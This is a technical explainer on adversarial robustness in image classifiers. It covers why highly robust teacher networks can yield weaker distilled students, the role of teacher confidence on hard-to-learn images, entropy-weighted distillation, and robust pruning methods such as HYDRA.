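Across the fifteen teachers in the table, the student's robust accuracy has a correlation of −0.22 with the teacher's robust accuracy and +0.26 with the logarithm of the teacher's size. The capacity-gap explanation would suggest a negative correlation with size, but with so few teachers, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. A simple correlation would miss a rise followed by a fall, and the two smallest teachers did produce mediocre students, but students' robust accuracy varies too much among teachers of similar size for any smooth curve to fit well.

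Eleven of the fifteen RSLAD students beat the 46.46% baseline, but only five beat the 49.23% that Zi and colleagues got from TRADES with the same architecture.

These students also failed differently from the ones that trained for 50 epochs. The students of the two teachers with three-run averages classified about 84% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the TRADES network, but attacks could easily fool them. Both experiments look like robust saturation in a plot of robust accuracy alone, but they probably have different causes.

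### Separating size from everything else

Four of the fifteen teachers are WideResNet-28-10s, and their students range from 41.08% to 49.56%, a spread of 8.5 points that teacher size can't explain. The students of the three WideResNet-70-16s are closer together, ranging from 47.38% to 50.94%.

The difference in size between teacher and student doesn't explain the results well either. The teacher with the worst student has only 3.3 times the student's parameters, fewer than the best teacher in either Zi and colleagues' experiment or this one. The WideResNet-34-20 has 16.5 times the student's parameters, and its student scored 50.58%.

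There is better evidence for the capacity-gap explanation in the same data. Three pairs of teachers each come from a single study and differ mainly in size:

- Chen and Lee's WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-34-20, with students at 52.21% and 50.58%.
- Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-82-8 and WideResNet-94-16, with students at 47.59% and 44.07%.
- The PreActResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million generated images, with students at 46.61% and 41.08%.

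In every pair, the larger teacher produced the weaker student with all six distillation methods. But the larger teacher was also more robust, and attacks made against the student transferred to it less often. Lee and Chung consider this lower transfer rate the more important factor.

Chen and Lee's pair of teachers comes closest to a controlled experiment. The two networks have the same depth, were trained by the same method and differ by only 0.8 points in robust accuracy. The wider one has four times the parameters, and its students were 0.8 to 2.0 points worse, depending on the distillation method. If size caused all of that difference, its effect is real but small next to the 8.5-point gap between the best and worst WideResNet-28-10.

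None of these studies varied the teacher's size while holding its training data, recipe and output confidence fixed. Confidence is the hardest to control, because a larger network trained in the same way often gives more confident outputs. One could adjust each teacher's temperature until the teachers' outputs on attacked images were equally uncertain, then distill each one into the same student. If the larger teachers still produced worse students, size would be a much more plausible cause.

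Varying the student would also help, since a large teacher should hurt a smaller student more. Lee and Chung's results for MobileNetV2 hint at this. They replaced the 63.38% WideResNet-28-10 teacher with the record network, which is ten times larger. Averaged over three runs, the ResNet-18 student improved under all six older methods, by 3.9 points with RSLAD. MobileNetV2 improved under only two of the six, and by 0.8 points with RSLAD. The smaller student gained less, as the explanation predicts, but the ResNet-18's improvement contradicts its prediction that a much larger teacher would make that student worse.

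### Different losses, different teachers

In the MMARD comparison, Wang and colleagues changed the loss function in two ways. The student learns to match the teacher's output on the attacked image instead of the clean one, and an extra term makes its predictions shift under attack in a similar way to the teacher's. With this loss, the students of all four teachers scored between 47.02% and 47.76%. The networks were the same size as before, so the steep drop with ARD and RSLAD must depend on the loss as well as on the teacher, and the student's small capacity probably doesn't fully explain it. Even so, the student gained nothing from the more robust teachers.

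In *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues argue that the KL term used by most distillation methods does harm when the student's predictions are far from the teacher's, because forcing the student to copy exact probabilities makes it fit the teacher's noise. They replaced KL in the student's loss with a rank correlation, which rewards the student for ranking the classes in the same order as the teacher. A second term trains the student to rely on the same regions of the image as the teacher.

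They tested a ResNet-18 student with five teachers whose AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 51.72% to 59.64%. Students trained with the older methods tended to get worse as the teacher got better, while students trained with the new loss improved. When the teacher changed from a WideResNet-28-10 at 55.34% to a WideResNet-34-10 at 59.87%, the RSLAD student fell from 50.49% to 49.95%, and the student with the new loss rose from 52.36% to 52.66%. That is a gain of only 0.3 points from a teacher 4.5 points more robust, and it could easily be chance.

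SAAD, Lee and Chung's method, also reduces the damage, but the strongest teachers still don't produce the best students. Its ResNet-18 students scored about 50.3% with either the record network or the WideResNet-28-10 (63.38%) as teacher, but 52.69% with the weaker WideResNet-34-20 (57.71%). The highest score among the fifteen teachers and six older methods was 53.45%. It came from the WideResNet-34-10 teacher (56.94%) with IGDM, a method that also trains the student to match how the teacher's outputs change as the input changes.

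The ranking of methods also depends on the teacher. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), which introduced IGDM, compared methods across several CIFAR-100 teachers. AdaAD clearly beat the other baselines with strong teachers but had almost no lead with weak ones, while IGDM was ahead with every teacher. On CIFAR-10, ARD beat the 46.46% TRADES baseline with only four of Lee and Chung's fifteen teachers, while RSLAD beat it with eleven and IGDM with twelve. A study that uses a single teacher can therefore make a method look useful or harmful depending on which teacher it uses.

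## Why a strong teacher can make a small student worse

In the last comparison, a WideResNet-70-16 and a WideResNet-28-10 were almost equally robust, but their ResNet-18 students differed by nearly ten points. Lee and Chung attribute such differences to the teacher's confidence. Some training images are too hard for a small network to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about them, distillation pushes the student to match that confidence, which it can do only by memorising accidental details. Attackers can then exploit those details on new images.

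Lee and Chung argue this in two papers. In 2025 they linked confidence to overfitting through experiments, and in 2026 they identified the hard images and proved theorems about a simplified student.

### Confidence, variance and overfitting

The entropy of a network's output probabilities $p_c$ measures how uncertain the network is about an image:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

It is zero when one class gets all the probability and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ when ten classes share it equally.

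Lee and Chung compared two "good" teachers with two "bad" ones. On average across six distillation methods, the good teachers' ResNet-18 students beat TRADES by more than 3 points, while the bad teachers' students fell short of it by more than 3. Lee and Chung attacked the students on training images, passed the attacked images to the teachers and computed the entropy of the teachers' outputs. The entropy was mostly close to zero for the bad teachers but varied widely for the good ones, although the good teachers could still classify the attacked images correctly.

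The next table describes the RSLAD students of all four teachers. The "late fall" is the drop in PGD-20 accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's adversarial variance | Student's late fall | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: WideResNet-34-10 (Chen and Lee) | 56.94% | 0.006 | 0.15 points | 0.981 |
| Good: WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 64.20% | 0.027 | 0.20 points | 0.677 |
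| Bad: WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 0.083 | 5.44 points | 0.199 |
| Bad: WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.38% | 0.306 | 7.01 points | 0.149 |

Adversarial variance measures how much a student's predictions under attack depend on which images it was trained on. To estimate it, Lee and Chung split the CIFAR-10 training set randomly into two halves, trained a student on each half with the same teacher, and attacked both students on the same test images. If $\hat{y}$ is one student's output under attack and $\bar{y}$ is the geometric mean of the students' outputs, rescaled to sum to one, the variance is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar{y}\,\|\,\hat{y})$. The expected cross-entropy under attack is the sum of this variance, a bias term (how far $\bar{y}$ is from the true label), and any noise in the labels. The order of the four teachers stayed the same when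 Lee and Chung used more splits or more repetitions.

Lee and Chung argue that confident teachers raise the variance and that high variance causes overfitting. The second claim is weaker than it looks, because variance and overfitting are largely two measurements of the same thing. A network that has memorised its own training images will give different predictions from one that has memorised different images.

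There is better evidence that confidence matters. Lee and Chung took the good WideResNet-70-16 and mixed the true label into its outputs:

$$t_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,T(x) + \alpha\, e_y,$$

where $e_y$ gives probability 1 to the true class. At $\alpha = 0$ the student learns from the teacher alone, and at $\alpha = 1$ from the label alone. As $\alpha$ rose, so did the student's variance, and overfitting increased with it. The student, the images and the teacher network were the same throughout, so the size gap cannot explain the change. But the mixing makes the targets more confident on every image at once, so the experiment doesn't reveal which images do the harm.

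### Transferable adversarial samples

Lee and Chung next asked whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ the one that attacks the teacher. A training image $x$ is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

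With the student's perturbation added to the input, the teacher's output is at least as close to its output under an attack on the teacher itself as to its output on the clean input.

Suppose a teacher assigns 90% probability to "frog" for a clean picture of a frog, and the worst perturbation for the teacher lowers this to 50% and raises "cat" to 40%. If a perturbation made to fool the student moves the teacher to 60% "frog" and 30% "cat", the image is transferable, but if the teacher stays near 90% "frog", it isn't. The teacher still picks "frog" in both cases. The two bad teachers were right on about 99% of the training images that Lee and Chung perturbed to fool the students.

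The share of transferable images predicts the student's robustness much better than the teacher's size or robust accuracy does. Across Lee and Chung's fifteen teachers, this share has a correlation of 0.90 with the RSLAD student's AutoAttack accuracy.

The correlation doesn't establish that a low transferable share causes bad results, because the share also depends on the student. Attacks on an overfitted student may transfer less because overfitting gives it unusual weaknesses. The share can also change with the same teacher. Lee and Chung kept the WideResNet-28-10 teacher and varied the number of attack steps and the perturbation budget during training. Stronger training attacks raised both the transferable share and the student's robust accuracy, and the two had a correlation of 0.94.

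They also trained on the two groups of images separately. A ResNet-18 learned from the 73.71% teacher on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, and then continued on only one group:

| Images used after epoch 90 | Number of images | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 44.42% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 44.00% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 43.05% |

Training on the transferable images, fewer than a tenth of the total, worked almost as well as training on the full set and better than training on the rest. Students that continued training on non-transferable images overfitted strongly, while those that continued on transferable ones did not. The non-transferable images still have some value, because the full set gave the best result.

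The argument is missing a step, because RSLAD never uses the teacher's output on the attacked image and therefore the teacher's entropy under attack can't affect an RSLAD student directly. That entropy must be a proxy for something else, such as the teacher's confidence on the clean image or how hard the image is for the student.

### Images that a small network can't learn robustly

In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung looked for the difficult images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each of six training methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers above. They then attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD, using each network at its most robust epoch. An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it when attacked, and learnable if all 60 classify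 it correctly.

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of training set | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where 14,727 images are unlearnable for MobileNetV2 and 6,867 for ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, 25,391 of the 100,000 training images are unlearnable for a PreActResNet-18, although that count is based on 30 networks.

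Lee and Chung examined what a ResNet-18 extracts from these images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's last internal features matched those of a given attacked image. This recovered recognisable objects for learnable images but produced noise or distorted shapes for unlearnable ones.

Lee and Chung found stronger evidence by shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images and leaving all other labels correct. They trained a ResNet-18 on this data with plain adversarial training, and it eventually fitted nearly all of the shuffled labels under attack. Its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy dropped sharply. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore contributed almost nothing to robust accuracy on new images.

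Memorising such images seems to make the network less robust on other images without harming its accuracy on clean ones. With plain adversarial training, 10.2% of test images were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last, while only 3.3% changed in the other direction. The final network still correctly classified over 95% of the images that had lost robustness when they were clean, but almost none at the full perturbation budget.

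The counts for the wide networks need to be read more cautiously. "Unlearnable" means that no network had fitted the image by its most robust epoch, and the random-label test shows that a ResNet-18 can fit these images later by memorising them. Wide networks may memorise them sooner. The counts also depend heavily on the training method. With plain adversarial training, the WideResNet-34-10 misclassified 2,608 images in all ten runs. When it learned from Chen and Lee's uncertain teacher, it misclassified 9,682, nearly as many as a ResNet-18 with the same teacher (10,464). The fall from 5,217 to 1,559 shows that larger networks fit more of the training set under attack, but they may have memorised some of the additional images.

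### A two-layer model of distillation

Lee and Chung then built a mathematical model in which they proved how a teacher's confidence leads to memorisation. Each input $X$ has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and consists of $P$ patches $x_1, \dots, x_P$, which are vectors of length $d$. One patch carries the class signal, and the rest contain random noise. The signal patch is $\alpha y u$ in most training inputs and $\alpha y v$ in a few, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal and $u$ and $v$ are directions, of which the student can detect only $u$.

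The student is a two-layer network with $m$ filters $w_r$. Its output simplifies to

$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \langle w_r, x_j\rangle^3,$$

and a positive output means the label $+1$. Its limited capacity enters as a fixed rule that every filter must stay orthogonal to $v$. When an image carries the signal $v$, the student receives only noise.

Both teachers in the model are robust, and both are highly confident on images with the signal $u$. The bad teacher also detects $v$ and is just as confident on images with $v$. The good teacher doesn't detect $v$ and gives each label a probability of one half on those images. The bad teacher is the more capable classifier, and is called "bad" only because of its effect on this student.

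Let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the true label and $s$ the student's probability for it under attack. The distillation loss and its derivative are

$$L = -q\log s - (1-q)\log(1-s), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,(y f)} = s - q.$$

Near the start of training, $s$ is about one half. On an image with the signal $v$, the bad teacher's $q$ is almost 1, so training keeps pushing the student's output towards the true label. The filters can't use $v$, so they can only fit the image's noise. The good teacher's $q$ is exactly one half, so the push vanishes. If noise later moves the student's output away from zero, $s - q$ has the sign that pushes it back.

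Lee and Chung proved that the student learns $u$ in every case, with high probability. Its robust error on new images with the signal $u$ then depends on the training:

- With plain adversarial training and no unlearnable images, the error tends to zero.
- With plain adversarial training and a few unlearnable images, the student memorises the noise of at least one of them, and the error is at least about one half.
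- With the bad teacher and a few unlearnable images, the result is the same as in plain adversarial training.
- With the good teacher and the same images, the student's responses to noise stay near their tiny initial values, and the error tends to zero.

The proof compares how fast the student learns the signal and the noise. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\sigma_0$ the scale of the initial weights, $\sigma_n$ the standard deviation of the noise and $N$ the number of training images. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student learns the signal after $T_0$ steps and memorises noise after $T_1$ steps, where

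$$T_0 \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\alpha^3\sigma_0}, \qquad T_1 \approx \frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_n^3\, d^{3/2}}.$$

Nearly every image contributes to learning $u$, but each noise pattern occurs in only one image, which is why $T_1$ contains the factor $N$. Lee and Chung assume the signal is strong enough to make $T_0$ shorter than $T_1$.

Once the student has learned $u$, it classifies the learnable images confidently and their gradients shrink, but the unlearnable images keep producing gradients. A filter's response to a noise patch grows at a rate proportional to the square of that response, so it rises slowly at first and then very quickly. After that, an attacker can outweigh the real signal in a new image by adding the memorised noise pattern, within the budget. The guarantee for the good teacher also holds only for a limited time, but that time is far longer than $T_1$.

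The third theorem closely fits the experiments on real images. If a fully confident teacher provides no more than the true label, its student should end up as robust as one trained with plain adversarial training. In Lee and Chung's 2025 experiments, a ResNet-18 scored 40.85% under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training. With the bad WideResNet-28-10 as teacher, it scored 40.79% with ARD and 40.57% with RSLAD. The corresponding scores for MobileNetV2 were 41.54%, 41.47% and 41.78%. The distilled students are less robust than TRADES networks, but about as robust as networks trained on the labels alone.

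### How far the model is from real training

The theorems assume conditions that no image collection meets. The dimension $d$ must exceed a multiple of $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, but $d$ is only 3,072. The number of unlearnable images must also be at most a fraction of $\log d$, which is fewer than eight for CIFAR-10, but 5,217 of its images are unlearnable for ResNet-18.

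The conditions may be stricter than necessary. Lee and Chung simulated the model with 200 training examples and a dimension of 100, well below $200^2 = 40{,}000$. As the share of unlearnable examples rose, plain adversarial training and the bad teacher still gave perfect robust accuracy on the training data, but that accuracy collapsed on the test data, while the good teacher's student stayed robust.

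They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. ResNet-18 overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images rose, both with plain adversarial training and with the bad WideResNet-28-10 as the teacher. With Chen and Lee's WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable. That student also never reached 100% robust accuracy in training, so it seems to have left some of the difficult images unfitted, as the theory predicts.

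A more basic limitation is that the student's inability to detect $v$ is an assumption. Without the fixed rule, a two-layer network of the same size could detect $v$ easily. The model therefore explains what happens if a student can't represent a useful feature, but not why a ResNet-18 couldn't represent features that a WideResNet can.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The theory suggests a way to choose a teacher before distilling it. The developer first trains a network with the student's architecture using plain adversarial training, and collects the training images that it misclassifies under attack at its best epoch. The developer then runs each candidate teacher on those attacked images and picks the one whose predictions have the highest average entropy. This takes far less compute than distilling every candidate, because it requires training only one reference network.

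Lee and Chung tested this on 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers with a ResNet-18 student. The average entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy, whether the reference network came from plain adversarial training or from TRADES. The teacher's robust accuracy had a weak negative correlation with the student's.

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung used five methods to compare a confident teacher, with an average entropy of 0.059, and an uncertain one, with an average entropy of 1.882. Students averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. The late fall in accuracy averaged 7.2 points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one.

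Varying the perturbation budget is another way to test this. With a smaller budget, fewer images are unlearnable, so the teacher's confidence should matter less. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students at five budgets, with each teacher's entropy in its column heading.

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Chen and Lee (1.906) | Rebuffi and colleagues (1.582) | Bartoldson and colleagues (0.872) | Gowal and colleagues (0.198) |
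|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

The gap between the best and worst students grows from 2 points at 2/255 to 13.6 points at 8/255. From 4/255 upwards, the students rank in the same order as their teachers do by entropy.

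The rule makes sense only among teachers that are already robust, because a teacher that gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy and teach nothing. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become without a teacher. Several of the 19 teachers also come from the same research groups, and one is a modified copy of another, so they are less varied than 19 independent models would be.

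The correlation is better evidence that confidence matters than that unlearnable images in particular matter. Lee and Chung compared their rule with choosing teachers by clean or robust accuracy, but a closer comparison would be choosing them by average entropy on all training images. If that predicted the student's robustness equally well, the unlearnable images would add nothing to the rule.

### The student's capacity and the teacher's confidence

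Lee and Chung present their account as a challenge to the capacity-gap explanation of Zi and colleagues, but the two are partly compatible. The student's capacity still matters because it affects which training images the student can't learn robustly, and the teacher's confidence on those images determines how much harm they do. Teacher size matters at most indirectly, since a larger teacher can fit more of the difficult images and may therefore be more confident about them.

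Two teachers with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture produced students with very different robustness. The teacher from Rebuffi and colleagues, trained on 1 million generated images, has an entropy of 1.582 on the difficult images. The teacher from Gowal and colleagues, trained on 100 million, is more robust but has an entropy of 0.059. With RSLAD, under slightly different training settings, the first teacher produced a ResNet-18 with 50.94% robust accuracy and the second produced one with 38.40%.

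The self-distillation results also fit this explanation. The last, overfitted checkpoint had memorised difficult images and was probably confident about them, which would explain why it was a worse teacher than the best checkpoint. A capacity gap can't explain this result, because the teacher and student had the same capacity.

It is still unclear why some robust networks become so confident, as Lee and Chung acknowledge. One possible cause is the amount of generated data, given the two WideResNet-70-16s, and another is the training targets. Chen and Lee trained their teachers with low-temperature distillation, so those networks may have learned their uncertainty from softened labels.

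It is also unclear whether strong teachers harm smaller students more. MobileNetV2 has 72% more unlearnable images than ResNet-18, which suggests that a confident teacher should harm it more. Measured against TRADES, MobileNetV2 lost more than ResNet-18 when RSLAD used the 73.71% teacher, but less when it used the bad WideResNet-28-10. A smaller network also has less capacity to memorise noise, which may partly offset the effect of its larger set of difficult images.

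### Entropy weighting as a test

If confident targets cause the damage, giving them less weight should help with bad teachers and make little difference with good ones. Lee and Chung designed SAAD to do this. It multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(T(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\, L_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i, \delta_i).$$

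$L_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing method, here AdaAD combined with IGDM. An image adds nothing to the sum if the teacher is completely certain about it.

As predicted, a ResNet-18 trained with the 73.71% teacher scored higher with SAAD (50.34%) than with RSLAD (44.42%). SAAD also reduced the student's late fall in accuracy from 5.4 points to 0.9, cut its variance by more than half, and raised its transferable share from 0.199 to 0.326. With Chen and Lee's WideResNet-34-20, a good teacher, SAAD scored only slightly higher than IGDM (52.69% against 52.55%), also as predicted.

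The weighting deserves only part of the credit for the gain, because SAAD also averages the student's weights. With the bad WideResNet-28-10 as teacher, the contributions separate as follows:

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| RSLAD without averaging | 40.57% |
| RSLAD with averaging | 46.60% |
| IGDM with averaging | 48.18% |
| SAAD | 50.35% |

Averaging accounts for 6.0 of the 9.8 points. Entropy weighting, together with a faster approximation of the attack, accounts for the last 2.2. Averaging also reduces overfitting, so its 6.0 points may include some of the gain that weighting would achieve without averaging.

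SAAD is also an inexact test of the 2026 theory, because it lowers the weight of every image on which the teacher is confident, including learnable ones, where confidence should be harmless. This may be why adding the weighting to ARD and RSLAD cut clean accuracy by about 2 points. A variant, SAAD-C, recovers some clean accuracy by training the student to match the teacher's clean outputs on the images to which SAAD gives little weight. With the 73.71% teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

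Using entropy as the weight is a heuristic. Lee and Chung wanted to favour transferable images, but checking each one would require a separate attack on the teacher. They proved that the left side of the transferability condition exceeds the right side by at least $H(T(x+\delta_S)) + \log m$, where $m$ is the teacher's smallest class probability under its own attack. They note that this bound gives little information when $m$ is tiny. In fact, with $C$ classes, the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the bound is never positive and can confirm that an image is transferable only when it equals zero.

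The experimental support is better. The teacher's entropy is higher on a transferable image than on a non-transferable one about 77% of the time. Weighting by entropy on attacked images also worked better than weighting by entropy on clean images. With the 73.71% teacher, clean-image weighting gave a student that scored 48.11%, 2.2 points below SAAD.

### Slack matching and MMARD

Two methods that start from differences between teacher and student also weaken the influence of the teacher's confidence. Yin and colleagues call theirs slack matching. It replaces KL in the student's loss with the Spearman rank correlation

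$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{C(C^2-1)},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference between the teacher's and the student's rank for class $c$. Exact ranks have no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation. With exact ranks, a teacher that gives "frog" 99% and one that gives it 40% set the same target, provided that the classes come in the same order. The student no longer has to match the teacher's confidence.

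An extended version of the method seems to contradict SAAD because it gives uncertain images less weight, yet it raised a ResNet-18 student from 52.66% to 53.40% with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. But the extension also lets the student rely on its own predictions and the true labels when the teacher gives the true class a low probability, so the weighting may not have contributed to the gain. Confident images may also do less harm when the loss compares only ranks.

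MMARD, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the teacher's output on the attacked image both to construct the attack and to train the student. Wang and colleagues argue that a teacher's clean predictions lie far from its decision boundary and so carry little information about it. Using the output on the attacked image also tends to soften the targets, because a teacher is usually less certain about attacked images. AdaAD uses the teacher's output in the same way, and it beat RSLAD with all fifteen of Lee and Chung's teachers, by 0.1 to 3.6 points.

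MMARD's second term compares the angle

$$\psi_T = \cos\angle\big(T(x)-e_y,\; T(x')-e_y\big)$$

with the same angle for the student, where $x'$ is the attacked image. The two vectors run from the true label to the teacher's clean and attacked outputs. The angle ignores their lengths, which reflect how confident the teacher is in the true class, and keeps only how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. The success of either method is therefore compatible with both the capacity-gap explanation and Lee and Chung's.

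A more direct experiment would soften a confident teacher's outputs only on the images that are unlearnable for the student and leave everything else unchanged. The control would soften its outputs on an equal number of learnable images. If only the first change prevented overfitting, the cause would be the teacher's confidence on unlearnable images, not its confidence in general. Having a different research group run the experiment on ImageNet would also test whether the explanation holds beyond the small images that Lee and Chung used.

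## Pruning a large robust network

Pruning, unlike distillation, keeps part of the large network. On CIFAR-10, the best recent methods delete 90% of a ResNet-18's weights with almost no loss of AutoAttack accuracy. On ImageNet, deleting the same share of a ResNet-50's weights reduces its robust accuracy by about a third.

### Which weights to delete

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning deletes whole filters or channels. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark of robust pruning methods. Structured pruning leaves a network with narrower layers, which runs faster on any hardware. Unstructured pruning keeps the layers at their original width but scatters zeros through them, which makes the network little faster on ordinary hardware. But it usually keeps more accuracy at the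 same sparsity, because it can choose each weight separately.

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Near a minimum of the loss, deleting a single weight $w$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. Magnitude pruning ignores $h$, which differs between the clean loss and the robust loss. A small weight that hardly matters on clean images may therefore matter a lot under attack.

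Adversarial training also leaves fewer weights near zero, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, so fewer can be deleted with little loss of accuracy. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) show the effect in *HYDRA*, where they used magnitude pruning to delete 99% of the weights of VGG-16, an older convolutional network with 15.3 million parameters. Clean accuracy fell by about a tenth after ordinary training, from 95.1% to 86.1%, while robust accuracy fell by about a third after adversarial training, from 51.9% to 34.1%.

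### HYDRA step by step

HYDRA chooses the weights by their effect on the robust loss. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $m$ a mask with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete. To keep $k$ weights, the method looks for the mask that solves

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N,\;\|m\|_0\le k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

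where $N$ is the number of weights, $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. There are far too many masks to try, so HYDRA learns a continuous importance score for each weight:

1. Train the full network adversarially. On CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and added 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels.
2. Give each weight a starting score proportional to its value, scaled by the largest weight in its layer.
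3. Freeze the weights and train the scores on the robust loss for 20 epochs. The network runs with only its highest-scoring weights (ignoring sign), and PGD attacks this pruned version. The update changes every score, so a weight that is currently switched off can return.
4. Keep the highest-scoring weights, delete the others for good, and continue adversarial training for another 100 epochs.

Every layer loses the same share of its weights. These are the CIFAR-10 robust accuracies under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts:

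| Sparsity | VGG-16, magnitude | VGG-16, HYDRA | WideResNet-28-4, magnitude | WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 51.9% | 51.9% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 90% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| 95% | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| 99% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 36.1% | 47.3% |

HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning grows with sparsity, reaching 7.6 points for VGG-16 and 11.2 for WideResNet-28-4. This advantage depends on the starting scores. With random scores, VGG-16 pruned to 90% sparsity reached only about 45%, less than with magnitude pruning. HYDRA is therefore best understood as a correction to magnitude pruning that starts from the same choice of weights, then swaps some large weights for smaller ones that matter more under attack.

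The losses also look similar under AutoAttack, a stricter test than PGD. The dense VGG-16 scored 48.3% and the 95% sparse one 44.8%, a difference of 3.5 points compared with 3.2 under PGD.

Sehwag and colleagues also trained networks that were sparse from the start. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a small network of 460,000 parameters at 75% sparsity kept only 0.74 of the dense network's robust accuracy, but 0.92 of its clean accuracy. With a budget of 2/255, it kept 0.79 of the robust accuracy. Larger networks lost less. A VGG-16 trained from scratch at 90% sparsity reached 45.6% robust accuracy, which was 0.88 of the dense network's.

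### A pruned large network or a small one trained from scratch

If a pruned network is more robust than a network of the same size that was small throughout training, then the extra weights helped training find a robust solution, even though the finished network doesn't need them. Ye and colleagues tested this with structured pruning, which gives both networks the same architecture.

Their method prunes during adversarial training, using an optimisation technique called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). It keeps the ordinary weights $\theta$, a sparse copy $z$ and a running record $u$ of the difference between them. Each round has three updates:

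$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|^2, \qquad z \leftarrow \Pi_S(\theta+u), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \theta - z.$$

$L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the robust loss, $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\Pi_S$ keeps the filters with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The penalty gradually pulls the weights towards the sparse copy, so deleting the other filters at the end does less damage.

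The next table gives PGD accuracies for networks whose width is $w$ times that of the smallest version. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and the ResNet at $w = 16$ is a full ResNet-18. Each "pruned" row shows the best result from any larger starting network.

| Network and training | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=4$ | $w=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST, from scratch | 11.35% | 11.35% | 91.38% | 93.51% |
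| LeNet on MNIST, pruned | 92.16% | 93.93% | 94.77% | 95.44% |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 10.00% | 33.29% | 36.30% | 37.67% |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10, pruned | 32.41% | 35.55% | 37.93% | 39.00% |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 34.40% | 42.45% | 44.99% | 47.28% |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, pruned | 38.01% | 43.17% | 47.19% | 48.00% |

The smallest MNIST network produced by pruning has 92% robust accuracy. It is the same size as the network that gave every image the same label in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, so that network failed because of its training, not because it was too small to represent a robust classifier. Ye and colleagues tried to train the small network directly with seven ways of setting the initial weights and three optimisers. Nearly every combination failed, and the best averaged 70.5% over ten runs.

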